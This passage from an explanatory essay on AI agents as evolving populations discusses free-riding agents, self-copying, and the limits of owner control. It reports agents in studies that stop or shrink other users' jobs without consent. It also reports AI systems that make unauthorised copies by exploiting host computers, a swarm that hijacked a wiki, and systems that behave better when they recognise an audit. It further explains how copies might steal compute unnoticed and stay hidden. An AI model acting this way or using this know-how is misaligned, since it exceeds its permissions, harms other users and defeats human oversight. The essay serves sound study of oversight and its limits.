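When team size rose from 4 to 16, the share of agents that ever acted on the computing budget fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value, so a user who judged only by results might well prefer the agents that interfere.

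Different remedies worked in different settings. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. Teams for four or eight users then did better than the coordinator. When personal assistants shared a group order, adding a lead made almost no difference. A software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages helped a lot. In reruns of failed cases, Opus 5 teams honoured the user's request 73 per cent of the time with the check and 46 per cent without it.

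Both studies were limited to single tasks, and no agent left more copies by doing well. They provide some evidence of how agents would behave before selection began, but they can't show whether free riders would spread over many rounds of copying.

### Agents that cross boundaries

Separation fails if agents can copy themselves out of it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite two studies as evidence that this is already possible. In one, AI systems replicated themselves without explicit instructions, and in the other, they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. Müller and colleagues say this capability could lead to uncontrolled evolution, but they don't claim that such evolution has begun.

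m depends on more than an agent's ability to copy itself. Each copy also needs computing time, which someone must pay for or the agent must steal unnoticed, and it must run long enough to make further copies before it is removed. An agent that succeeds in half its attempts but lasts a day on each new computer may have a lower m/e than one that succeeds once in a hundred attempts and stays hidden for a year. Success rates in a test are useful, but they need to come with estimates of how long copies survive.

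Agents can also cross a boundary without copying themselves. Paliskara and colleagues cite a swarm of OpenAI agents that hijacked a public wiki in 2026. Owners could therefore badly underestimate m if they calculate it from the network they think they built. In Tierra, a program could write only to its own memory, but it could read the memory of every other program, which was enough for parasites to exploit their hosts.

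Boudry is reassured that in biology, parasites almost never kill off their host populations and viruses often become less lethal. The RNA experiments give reason for caution. Parasites destroyed their hosts in bulk solution, and RNA died out repeatedly in the 2026 reactor, where it had droplets but an unfavourable schedule of dilution and mixing. In Takeuchi and Hogeweg's simulations, milder parasites succeeded because harmful ones ruined their own local groups before they could found new ones. A parasite that can move to another group within seconds doesn't suffer from the ruin of the one it leaves. We also see mostly the hosts that survived, so the biological record may look more reassuring than it should.

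### Whether owners would use their control

People can deliberately select among groups of AI systems by auditing a group, resetting it, or denying it computing time. Such sorting was decisive in the first droplet experiment, and for AI systems, unlike RNA, nobody would have to explain how it arose naturally. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) argues more generally that outside structures and cultural practices can give groups inherited differences in success. If children received copies of their parents' AI devices, for example, a person and a device could come to succeed or fail as a unit. A device that harmed its user's family would then be less likely to be passed on.

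Deliberate selection can act only on what evaluators detect. Müller and colleagues object that evaluators will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, as breeders judge animals, which limits the search for rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 tasks, an audit of 1,000 tasks has about a 10 per cent chance of catching a failure. A 95 per cent chance would take about 30,000 tasks. A system that behaves better whenever it recognises an audit could pass any number of audits.

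Boudry accepts that developers may increasingly have to select on behaviour without understanding the mechanism, but replies that breeders did this for thousands of years. The comparison is fair for traits that breeders could see. But a dog couldn't spread by copying itself before its owner noticed a problem, so discovering a fault late did less harm.

The owners' interests may be a greater obstacle than detection. The experimenters who sorted droplets wanted active ribozymes and gained nothing from parasites, but a company may profit from an agent that free-rides on everyone else. Suppose an agent that ignores a rule earns its owner 105 a quarter instead of 100, and inspectors catch it in one quarter out of ten. The owner then has a reason to remove it only if the fine exceeds 50, or half a quarter's income. With smaller fines, competition among companies spreads the parasite, as sorting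 droplets for the wrong activity would.

Careful owners also cannot fully protect themselves if others are careless. In the earlier example of 1,000 groups, each infected group at first infects another every 30 days, and the parasite dies out if every owner resets their group after 15 days. If the owners of 200 groups never reset them, all 200 eventually become infected and keep infecting the other 800. About 106 of those 800 are then infected at any time, even though their owners still reset them after 15 days. These owners can lower that number by cutting links to the 200, resetting faster, or persuading someone to regulate the other 200 owners.

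This is an argument for the remedy that Müller and colleagues favour, which is to keep the reproduction of AI systems under "absolute and complete" central human control. They think the stakes justify acting before the danger is certain. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, citing the deaths from air pollution that followed when countries gave up nuclear power. Yet he also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. The two sides disagree about how close such agents are to evolving on their own, but much less about whether to allow it.
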